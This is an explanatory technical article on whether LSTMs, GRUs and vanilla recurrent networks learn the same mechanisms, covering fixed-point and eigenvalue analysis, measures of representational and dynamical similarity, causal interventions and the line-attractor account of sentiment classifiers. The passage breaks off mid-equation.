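# Do LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla recurrent networks learn the same internal mechanisms?

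## Recurrent networks and the tools for reading their dynamics

A recurrent neural network is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers built speech recognisers and translation systems on such networks, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. In symbols, the network is an update rule:

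$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, with one entry for each of the network's $N$ units, $x_t$ is the current input (such as a word coded as a vector), and $F$ is the same function at every step. A linear readout, $y_t = V h_t + d$, turns the state into an output such as a sentiment score. Training adjusts the weights in $F$ and in the readout until the outputs match the desired ones, but it doesn't specify how the network should produce them. A network's mechanism is the internal process that turns inputs into output, described at a stated level of detail. Because anything the network retains from earlier inputs must be in $h_{t-1}$, explaining the mechanism is largely a matter of explaining how the hidden state changes from step to step.

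### Four update rules

Recurrent designs differ in their choice of $F$. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) sets out the four designs that matter here, and the equations below follow it with some letters changed. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The function $\phi$ is either tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, or the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

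The vanilla RNN has no gates:

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

It overwrites its whole state at every step. Anything it keeps, it keeps because the weights in $W$ happen to reproduce it.

The update-gate RNN, or UGRNN, which Collins and colleagues introduced as a minimally gated design, computes the same kind of new content, here called the candidate $a_t$, and adds one gate:

$$a_t = \phi(W_a h_{t-1} + U_a x_t + b_a), \qquad g_t = \sigma(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)$$

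$$h_t = g_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t) \odot a_t$$

A unit keeps its old value when its entry in the update gate $g_t$ is near 1, and takes the candidate value when that entry is near 0.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a design of 2014 by Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues, has the same update gate and a second gate $r_t$ inside the candidate:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r), \qquad a_t = \phi(W_a (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + U_a x_t + b_a)$$

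The last line of the UGRNN equations then applies unchanged. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. When $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, is the oldest of the gated designs and the most elaborate. It keeps a second vector, the cell $c_t$, and has three gates, $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$, each with the same form as $g_t$ and its own weights:

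$$a_t = \phi(W_a h_{t-1} + U_a x_t + b_a), \qquad c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot a_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state the LSTM keeps, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell state it passes to $h_t$. The LSTM sets the weights on old and new content independently, whereas in the UGRNN and the GRU they sum to one. An LSTM cell can therefore keep its old value in full and add to it, which matters for counting. An LSTM's full state is $c_t$ and $h_t$ stacked, so it has twice as many numbers as the LSTM has units.

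Collins and colleagues tested whether gates give a network abilities that the vanilla design lacks. They used hundreds to thousands of training runs for most combinations of task, design and size, and found little difference. Every design stored roughly five bits of task information per parameter and about one real number of input history per unit. The vanilla RNN had slightly more capacity but was far harder to train. They concluded that gated networks have an advantage almost entirely because they are easier to train. Similar capacity makes a shared mechanism possible but not inevitable, since two networks of equal capacity can still use it differently.

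### Why anyone still studies them

Transformers displaced the LSTM and the GRU in language modeling because their attention mechanism handles all positions of a training text in parallel, whereas a recurrent network has to finish step $t-1$ before it can start step $t$. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) still describes transformers as the dominant language-model architecture.

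Training has since become less strictly sequential. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treated all the steps of a sequence as one large system of equations and solved it in parallel by Newton's method. They trained GRU and LSTM variants with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size, though they first had to simplify how the units feed into one another. Nonlinear recurrent networks can also track the arrangement of a set of objects through a long series of permutations, which transformers and simpler linear recurrent networks cannot do, according to *M$^2$RNN* (2026). But recurrent networks are poor at recalling arbitrary earlier text, because their fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information. Hybrid models therefore combine recurrent and transformer layers, as *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at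 the Token Level* (2026) explains.

Recurrent networks are attractive for studying learned mechanisms because their whole memory is one vector updated by a fixed rule, and mathematicians have long had a theory of such systems.

### One unit, worked by hand

A vanilla network with a single unit and no input updates its state by $h_t = \tanh(w\,h_{t-1})$. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, so here it is a solution of $h = \tanh(wh)$.

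With $w = 0.9$ the only solution is $h = 0$, and the state shrinks towards it from any start. With $w = 1.5$ there are three solutions: 0, about +0.859 and about −0.859. Each step multiplies a small deviation from a fixed point by approximately the slope of the update there, which is $w(1 - h^2)$. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so deviations grow and the state moves away from 0. At ±0.859 it is about 0.39, so deviations die out quickly. The unit can therefore store one bit, and an input pulse that pushes the state across zero flips it from one stable point to the other.

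The slope also gives the duration of memory. If each step multiplies a deviation by $\lambda$, then after $t$ steps $\lambda^t$ of it remains. Setting $\lambda^t$ equal to the exponential decay $e^{-t/\tau}$ yields

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

which, for a decaying deviation, is the number of steps after which about 37% is left. A slope of 0.9 gives a time constant of about 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives about 99.5, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. The differences are large in practice. After 200 steps, the length of a short review, 0.999 leaves 82% of the original deviation, 0.99 leaves 13%, and 0.9 leaves less than a billionth.

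An update gate changes this number directly. With a constant gate $g$, the unit follows $h_t = g\,h_{t-1} + (1-g)\tanh(w\,h_{t-1})$. Its fixed points still satisfy $h = \tanh(wh)$, so the gate doesn't move them, but the slope changes from $\mu$ to $g + (1-g)\mu$. With $w = 0.9$ and $g = 0.9$, the slope at zero rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the memory lasts about ten times as long. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (Jordan, Sokół and Park, 2021) established the general result for a GRU in continuous time, where the update gate changes how fast the state moves but not the layout of the fixed points. The reset gate does change the layout. Two GRU units without it can have at most four stable points, but with it Jordan and colleagues found arrangements that work as five-state memories.

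When $w = 1$, the state decays slowly to zero, even though the slope at zero is exactly 1 and the formula predicts memory that never fades. The decay occurs because tanh curves slightly away from a straight line. From a start near 1, the state falls to about 0.1 after 150 steps. When the slope is this close to 1, the straight-line approximation can no longer determine what eventually happens to the state. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) mentions this as a theoretical weakness of the whole approach that has seemed to cause little trouble in practice.

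### From one unit to hundreds

A trained network has many units, and plots of their individual activity over time are mostly unreadable. Analysts usually begin by running the network on many test inputs, collecting every hidden state it visits, and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which those states vary most. If two or three directions carry most of the variance, analysts can plot the motion of hundreds of units in two or three dimensions. The plot shows the path the state takes but doesn't explain why it takes that path.

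For that, researchers turn to fixed points. The method they use goes back to Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, a paper that the journal *Neural Computation* published in 2013. Their hypothesis was that the fixed points near a network's usual trajectories, together with the approximately linear motion around each of them, reveal how the network computes. To find the points they defined a quantity $q$ that measures the squared speed of the state and minimised it numerically. They worked in continuous time. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used the version for networks that move in discrete steps:

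$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

The zero stands for an absent input. If a task includes a constant cue, the analyst holds the cue at its value, and each cue then has its own fixed points.

Running a network until it settles almost never finds its unstable fixed points. The unit with $w = 1.5$, started at 0.3, climbs to 0.859, and it reaches the unstable point at 0 only if it starts exactly there. Minimising $q$ from 0.3 leads to 0 instead, because the speed decreases in that direction. Finding unstable points matters in networks with many units, where much of the computation often depends on them.

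The function $q$ has many minima, so the search has to start from many places. Researchers take the starting states from the network's own activity during the task, which keeps the search in regions the network uses. Sussillo and Barak used 600 starting states for one of their networks, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000, and *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used 1,000. None of these numbers guarantees that the search finds every fixed point. For a restricted class of networks, one can compute all the fixed points exactly, and *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) did so for a network with 17 fixed points. With the same amount of computation, an approximate search (a different algorithm from the minimisation of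 $q$) generally missed some of them. If two networks seem to differ by one or two fixed points, the difference may therefore come from the search rather than the networks.

The analyst also has to choose how slowly a state must move to count as a fixed point. The sentiment study accepted any state with $q$ below $10^{-8}$ and got similar results with other thresholds. *JEDI* (2026) used $10^{-15}$ for a memory task and $10^{-9}$ for models of recordings from motor cortex. Sussillo and Barak defended the use of slow-moving points, arguing that a 30-second task does not require a memory that lasts forever and that a very slow point behaves like a fixed one over that time. In this literature, "fixed points" therefore usually include approximate ones.

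### Which inputs a network keeps, and where

Around each fixed point $h^*$ the analyst replaces the curved update by its best linear approximation. With many units the slope becomes a table of slopes, the Jacobian $J$, whose entry $J_{ij}$ gives the change in unit $i$ at the next step per unit of change in unit $j$ now. A second Jacobian, $J^{\text{inp}}$, does the same for the inputs. Writing $\Delta h$ for the deviation from $h^*$,

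$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t$$

The matrix $J$ then splits into modes, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_a$, a right eigenvector $r_a$ and a left eigenvector $\ell_a$. The eigenvalue plays the part that the slope played for one unit: magnitude below 1 means decay, above 1 growth, near 1 persistence, and the same formula for $\tau$ applies. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation, with the angle giving the frequency. An input $x$ that arrived $k$ steps ago now contributes

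$$\sum_{a} \lambda_a^{k}\; r_a\, \left(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x\right)$$

The bracket is a single number, the amount of the input that enters mode $a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of that amount that remains after $k$ steps. The vector $r_a$ is the direction in state space along which the network stores it.

The left and right eigenvectors of a mode can point in quite different directions. Take two units with

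$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

One mode has eigenvalue 1, right eigenvector (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 1). An input that moves only the second unit sets the state to (0, 1). The next states are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), and the state settles at (1, 0), so the first unit ends up holding an input that arrived through the second. An input that sets the state to (1, −1) has a product of zero with the left eigenvector. This state halves at every step, even though its first unit starts at 1, the same value that unit holds after the first input is stored. Someone who looked only at which units each input moves would wrongly predict that the network forgets the first input and stores the second.

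The linear approximation is imperfect. For the LSTM in their sentiment study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the true next state with the linear prediction from the nearest fixed point and found an error of around 10% per step. These errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised network classified texts much worse than the original. Eigenvalues also describe only how a deviation from a fixed point behaves in the long run. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) reports that in the Continuous Thought Machine, a newer recurrent architecture, all the eigenvalues at the fixed points lie below 1 in magnitude, yet some deviations can grow for a step before they shrink. Any claim about learned dynamics also needs a comparison with untrained networks. In the same paper, untrained networks had stable fixed points too, so the stability came from the architecture rather than from training.

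### Attractors, saddles, cycles and lines

A point attractor is a fixed point whose eigenvalues all have magnitude below 1, so nearby states converge on it. A saddle attracts along most directions and repels along one or a few. Sussillo and Barak found both in a network of 1,000 units that they had trained as a three-bit memory, in which brief pulses on three input lines set three outputs to +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points, which had arisen through training rather than design. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, which served as switches between memories. As Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened an input pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle and then crossed to the next attractor. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

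A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby states approach and then follow indefinitely. There is usually an unstable fixed point inside the loop. Jordan and colleagues produced a limit cycle in a network of two GRU units by giving it recurrent weights that rotate the state. As they reduced the angle of rotation, a stable fixed point became unstable and a limit cycle grew around it. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 different frequencies, each set by a constant input, and found a fixed point in the middle of every loop. The linear approximation at each fixed point predicted the frequency well, even though the state never came near that point.

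A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. Each has one eigenvalue at 1, with its right eigenvector along the line, and all its other eigenvalues are smaller in magnitude. States quickly approach the line and then stay there until an input moves them. Each input that affects the slow mode, the one with eigenvalue 1, moves the state along the line from its current position, so that position records a running total. A plane attractor keeps two running totals in the same way.

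Trained networks seem to form these continuous structures only approximately. Jordan and colleagues could not get a GRU to form an exact line attractor, but they found a stretch of very slow points around a true fixed point. Sussillo and Barak found a similar approximation in a network trained to report the average of the last two pulses it had received, which required it to store two numbers. The network had a sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. Without input, its state drifted visibly across the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but the drift hardly mattered over a trial of about 30 seconds.

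Vanilla RNNs, UGRNNs, GRUs and LSTMs follow different update rules, but with careful training they have nearly the same capacity. Researchers can train them separately on the same task and compare the mechanisms they learn by finding each network's fixed points, slow modes and the directions in which it stores its inputs. The question is whether the mechanisms match, and whether the answer still holds with a different training run, different data or a more detailed comparison.

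## What counts as the same mechanism

Two networks trained from different random starting weights almost never end up with the same weights. Saying that they share a mechanism therefore means that they match in some respect and that their remaining differences don't matter. Universality is the general claim that networks trained separately on the same task learn the same mechanism. Researchers got the term from two sources.

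### Universality in physics and in the circuits programme

As water nears its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and steam shrinks to zero as a power of the distance from that temperature. The magnetisation of certain magnets shrinks to zero with the same power, about 0.326, as they near their own critical temperature. Physicists put such systems in one universality class, even though water and magnets have little in common at the scale of atoms. Membership depends on a few properties, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system, so physicists can calculate the power in the simplest member of the class, the Ising model, in which each site of a grid holds a spin that points up or down.

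Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, the group behind the sentiment study, brought this idea to recurrent networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They argued that if some properties stay constant across designs, theorists could work them out in the simplest design, and neuroscientists should expect them in any brain circuit that solves the same task. Properties that vary with the design could help show which design a brain circuit resembles. Physicists have a theory of which details are irrelevant, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that such a theory is largely lacking for recurrent networks. They cite a few exceptions, and add that one might view Mitchell Feigenbaum's analysis of certain one-variable maps as an analysis of networks with a single unit.

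The second source is research on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described networks in terms of features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activity, and circuits, which are sets of features and the weights connecting them. They conjectured that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that units that detect curves and units that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture appeared in four image classifiers of different design. In their view, a proper test would have to show that the same features form in many models, and then that the same weights connect them. Correlated activity isn't enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures. They also allowed that some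 findings might transfer between models and others might not.

Later work points to that middle position. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) compared transformers of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Models in the Qwen family shared a consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads wrote the information the task required. Models from other families behaved similarly, but that information appeared much earlier in them and was spread over many components. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) found more in common between pairs of large vision models, where a few hundred shared features reproduced 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. This shows that shared features suffice for most of the task, but not that the two models compute in the same way.

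### Seven levels of comparison

A claim of universality is incomplete unless it specifies the level at which the networks match. Seven levels recur in the literature, and the table lists them roughly from loosest to strictest.

| Level | Two networks match when |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on trained inputs | they give the same outputs on inputs like those in training |
| Behaviour on novel inputs | they also give the same outputs, errors included, on inputs unlike those in training |
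| Causal variables | both store the same intermediate quantities, and altering one of these has the same effect on both outputs |
| Fixed-point topology | their fixed points agree in number and stability, and the same transitions connect them |
| Linearised dynamics | near corresponding fixed points their modes have the same eigenvalues, and inputs and readout couple to those modes in the same way |
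| Representational geometry | their hidden states have the same arrangement across inputs |
| Weights | their weight matrices agree once the units of one network are renumbered |

Testing networks on new inputs can reveal differences that don't show up in training. For example, two networks that store a number for 20 steps may behave very differently over 40. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) doubled the length of the delay in one task and of the whole trial in three others, then recorded how widely the errors of equally well-trained networks varied.

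The order in the table is disputable. Identical weights guarantee a match at every other level, but a match at one middle level doesn't always guarantee a match at the looser ones, as two small examples show.

Take a linear network of two units, with update $h_t = A h_{t-1} + b\,x_t$ and output $y_t = c^{\top} h_t$, where

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

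The first unit adds up the inputs, the second loses half its value at each step, and the output reports the first. Now build another network whose state is always $g_t = P h_t$:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad PAP^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The transformed network's input vector becomes $Pb = (2, 1)$ and its readout becomes $(1, -1)$. After one pulse of size 1, the original network passes through the states (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.25), and the transformed one passes through (2, 1), (1.5, 0.5) and (1.25, 0.25). Both output 1 at every step, and their outputs match on every other input sequence too. Both have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, but their geometries differ. The two right eigenvectors are at 90° in the original network and at 45° in the transformed one. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart in the original, correspond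 to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 1 apart. An analyst inspecting single units would find one that holds the running total only in the original network.

The input vector and the readout must change along with the matrix. If the transformed network kept the original input vector (1, 1) and readout (1, 0), a pulse would set its state to (1, 1), which would then decay to (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). The pulse would be lost, even though the eigenvalues would still be 1 and 0.5. Matching eigenvalues are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the inputs also reach the same modes and the readouts use them.

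Two networks can also have the same geometry but different dynamics. Suppose every trial presents a number in two forms, as a pulse $p_t$ at the start on one input line and as a steady signal $s_t$ on another. A one-unit "adder" network follows $h_t = h_{t-1} + p_t$, and a one-unit "copier" follows $h_t = s_t$. Both hold the number throughout every trial, so no measure computed from their hidden states can distinguish them. But the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ is 1 in the adder and 0 in the copier, and if the steady signal stops halfway through a trial, only the adder still holds the number.

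So neither geometry nor linearised dynamics is the stricter level. Causal variables and behaviour on novel inputs are just as hard to rank. For example, two networks can both store a running total on texts of ordinary length, while one saturates on longer texts.

### Measuring geometry

The usual geometric measures start from two tables of hidden states, $X$ and $Y$, one from each network, recorded on the same inputs. Each row is a time step and each column is a unit, with the column's mean subtracted.

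Singular vector canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA, works in two steps. It first reduces each table to its leading principal components, typically as many as hold about 95% of the variance. It then looks for a weighting of the components in each table such that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible,

$$\rho_1 = \max_{u,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xu,\ Yv)$$

and repeats the search for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots$, and one minus the score serves as a distance.

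The second step allows any linear weighting, so it gives the original and transformed networks a perfect score if the first step discards nothing. But if one direction has variance 1 and another has variance 25, the smaller one holds less than 4% of the total, so the 95% rule removes it even if the readout depends only on that direction. The average also gives minor and major components equal weight. Both networks receive the same inputs, so their states are somewhat correlated even before training. This helps explain how SVCCA can rate a trained network as more similar to an untrained network than to another trained one.

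Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, weights directions by their variance instead of cutting some off. In its linear form it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, but not the shear that $P$ applies. If the original network's states spread equally in both directions, its CKA with the transformed network is $3/\sqrt{14}$, or about 0.80, although the two compute the same function.

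CKA has a worse failure. Suppose that one network contains an exact copy of another's one-dimensional mechanism and adds activity, unrelated to the task, with nine times the variance. CKA between them falls to 0.11, and more irrelevant activity would push it as close to zero as one likes. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, met this problem when they wanted to train networks that solved a familiar task in an unfamiliar way. If they had penalised similarity as CKA measures it, a network could have escaped the penalty by hiding the usual solution among noise. They penalised linear predictivity instead:

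$$r^2(X, Y) = 1 - \min_{M} \frac{\lVert XM - Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y \rVert_F^2}$$

This is the share of $Y$ that a linear map from $X$ can predict, and it depends on the direction. In the example with added noise, the plain network predicts only a tenth of the padded network's activity, but the padded network predicts all of the plain network's. The second direction therefore detects the hidden copy, and Qian and Pehlevan used that direction. Their networks solved the tasks without keeping information at fixed points, and differed from ordinary networks in geometry, fixed points and dynamical similarity analysis. The choice of measure matters less when solutions differ this much.

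### Measuring dynamics

Maheswaranathan and colleagues wanted to compare networks without regard to the exact positions of their hidden states. For networks trained to remember three bits, they reduced each one to a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the network 100 times a small distance from each fixed point and weighted the arrows from that node by the proportion of runs that settled at each point. A stable point has an arrow only to itself, while a saddle has arrows to the stable points on either side. They sorted the nodes by the output each fixed point produces, wrote each graph as a matrix, and took the Euclidean distance between the matrices of two networks.

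The fixed-point graph omits speed. Adding an update gate fixed at 0.9 to the single vanilla unit with recurrent weight 1.5 leaves its three fixed points, and therefore its graph, unchanged. But a small disturbance at a stable point shrinks to 39% of its size per step in the vanilla unit and only to 94% in the gated one. This is a large omission when studying the effect of gates, so a comparison also needs the eigenvalues.

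The graph also requires both networks to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks whose number differed from the most common one. This removed fewer than 10% of the networks, but those were the most likely to have learned a different mechanism, so agreement among the rest is somewhat inflated. For a line attractor, where the number of points depends on how many the search returns, they used a different graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours.

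Dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only recordings of activity. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method expands each network's activity over time into a space of higher dimension and fits a matrix that predicts the next step from the current one. It then compares the two fitted matrices, $A_x$ and $A_y$, after the best possible rotation or reflection $C$:

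$$d_{\mathrm{DSA}}(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C \in O(n)} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

Here $O(n)$ is the set of all rotations and reflections in $n$ dimensions. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Guilhot and colleagues in which DSA was more robust to noise than geometric measures and better at detecting differences relevant to behaviour.

DSA is stricter than a measure of topology, though it is often presented as one. Applied directly to $A$ and $PAP^{-1}$, it gives 0.38 rather than 0, because no rotation turns eigenvectors 45° apart into eigenvectors 90° apart. It can also be too lenient. The adder and the copier produce the same recordings, so DSA fits them with the same matrix and puts them at distance zero. Whenever inputs drive a network throughout a trial, the fitted matrix mixes the network's own dynamics with patterns in the inputs. The distance also depends on DSA's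 settings, so Huang and colleagues fixed those settings within each task and compared the distances between networks with those between separate samples of activity from one network.

Weights seem to need no such care, but even there the analyst has to decide which differences to ignore. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so Huang and colleagues took the smallest distance over all renumberings $Q$:

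$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_{Q}\ \lVert W_1 - Q^{\top} W_2\, Q \rVert_F$$

In a vanilla tanh network, you can also reverse the sign of a unit, its bias and the weights that connect it to everything else without changing the network's outputs. This distance still counts the two versions as different. For example, if two units excite each other with weight 1, reversing one of them gives two units that inhibit each other with weight −1, at a distance of 2.83 from the original.

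### Testing by intervention

All the measures so far compare activity or equations without altering them. An interchange intervention alters the activity to test whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The method is part of causal abstraction, a framework in which an algorithm counts as a description of a network if interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects.

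Suppose the proposed algorithm keeps a running total. The analyst runs the network on one text, the base, to a point where the total should be 3 and the remaining words are worth 2, and on another text, the source, to a point where the total should be 1. The analyst copies the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the total from the source run into the base run, then continues the base run. The algorithm now predicts a final total of 3 instead of 5. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

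The relevant part of the state need not be a single unit. In general the analyst uses a reversible map $\varphi$ that rewrites the state in new coordinates, swaps some of these, and maps back:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{base}})\ \text{with the chosen coordinates taken from}\ \varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

The intervention swaps $h_1$ in the original two-unit network and $g_1 - g_2$ in the transformed one, and both networks pass every test. The adder also passes, but the copier fails because the steady signal overwrites the swapped value at the next step. On these small examples, the intervention gives the desired result in both cases, and none of the measures based on recordings does.

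For larger networks, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find $\varphi$ among orthogonal maps, the rotations and reflections that also appear in DSA. High accuracy is evidence only about the variables in the proposed algorithm. Two networks could both pass a test for tracking a running total while storing it on quite different sets of fixed points. A swap can also produce a state that the network never reaches by itself. Makelov and colleagues warned that such states may activate dormant pathways, so that the intervention succeeds through a route the network doesn't normally use.

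### Can any two networks be made to match?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on $\varphi$, a network that solves a task can pass the test for any algorithm that produces the same outputs. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, there is always a map that gives perfect accuracy under swaps between real inputs. Because each input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently flexible map can assign to that state whatever value the algorithm's variable has for that input, like an entry in a lookup table. If such maps were allowed, any two networks that solve a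 task would share every algorithm for it, and universality would be true by definition.

Gradient descent can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They used an eight-layer nonlinear map to align the largest model almost perfectly with a simple algorithm at every stage of training, and even before training, when the weights were random. The model started to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps. In a separate test on a small network that compares pairs of vectors, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy when the network's weights were random.

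There are several replies, most of which Sutter and colleagues discuss. One is to allow only linear maps. These came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained language model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which is part of what we want to find out, and Sutter and colleagues concede that they cannot justify the restriction formally. A more convincing reply is to test the map on material it was not fitted to. When they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, as one would expect if the map were a lookup table.

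Recurrent networks offer some further protection. The theorem allows a different map at each layer and covers only algorithms without loops. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so an analyst can require one map for all steps and test it on longer sequences. In a recurrent network with a few strong attractors, different histories also soon lead to practically identical states, so a map can't recover the differences between those histories.

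A related objection, which doesn't depend on flexible maps, is that one network can have many incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible explanation. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five units. If one network has thousands of incompatible explanations, an analyst may find the same explanation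 in two networks only because they looked for it in both.

Méloux and colleagues describe two responses. A pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Someone who wants a single explanation needs stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, or to pass several independent kinds of test. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. It's uncertain how far the result extends. XOR has only four input patterns, apart from the noise they added, so an explanation has few cases to match. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten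 zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to XOR. A recurrent network that must be correct at every step of a sequence of any length faces many more constraints than either of these networks, but no one has done a comparable count for one.

Most claims that LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla networks share a mechanism concern fixed-point topology and linearised dynamics, including the claims about line attractors in sentiment classifiers, stored bits and oscillations. An analyst finds fixed points and eigenvalues from the network's own update rule, without fitting a map to a proposed algorithm, so the theorem of Sutter and colleagues doesn't directly apply to them. The topology and eigenvalues also stay the same under a change of coordinates such as $P$. The evidence on counting relies more on what single units encode and on behaviour with longer sequences, and the evidence on belief states relies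 on geometry, usually through a linear map from hidden states to probabilities. Networks can match at one of these levels and differ at another, as the two-unit networks do.

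## Adding up sentiment along a line attractor

In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues made the best-known claim that recurrent networks of different designs learn the same mechanism. Their claim concerns sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, UGRNNs and vanilla RNNs on three collections: 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, 50,000 strongly worded film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Each network received a text one token (roughly a word) at a time. After the last token, a linear readout turned the hidden state into a number, positive for favourable texts and negative for unfavourable ones. For each of the twelve combinations of design and collection, they analysed the network that did best on a validation set.

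### The mechanism in the Yelp LSTM

The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden states, while the states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more directions. In the trained network, the state began near the middle of the plot and moved step by step towards one end during a favourable review and the other end during an unfavourable one. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" pushed it in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly moved it.

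A line attractor would produce this pattern, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for one. When they switched off the input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps, wherever it started. They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve that ran in nearly the same direction as the readout weights.

They then linearised the LSTM at each of these points and found that nearly all the modes decayed quickly. The slowest had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the average Yelp review has about 175 words. Only a few modes can therefore carry information from the start of a review to its end, and they concentrated on the slowest.

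In the linear approximation, a word $x$ that arrived $k$ tokens before the end changes the final output, through the slowest mode, by

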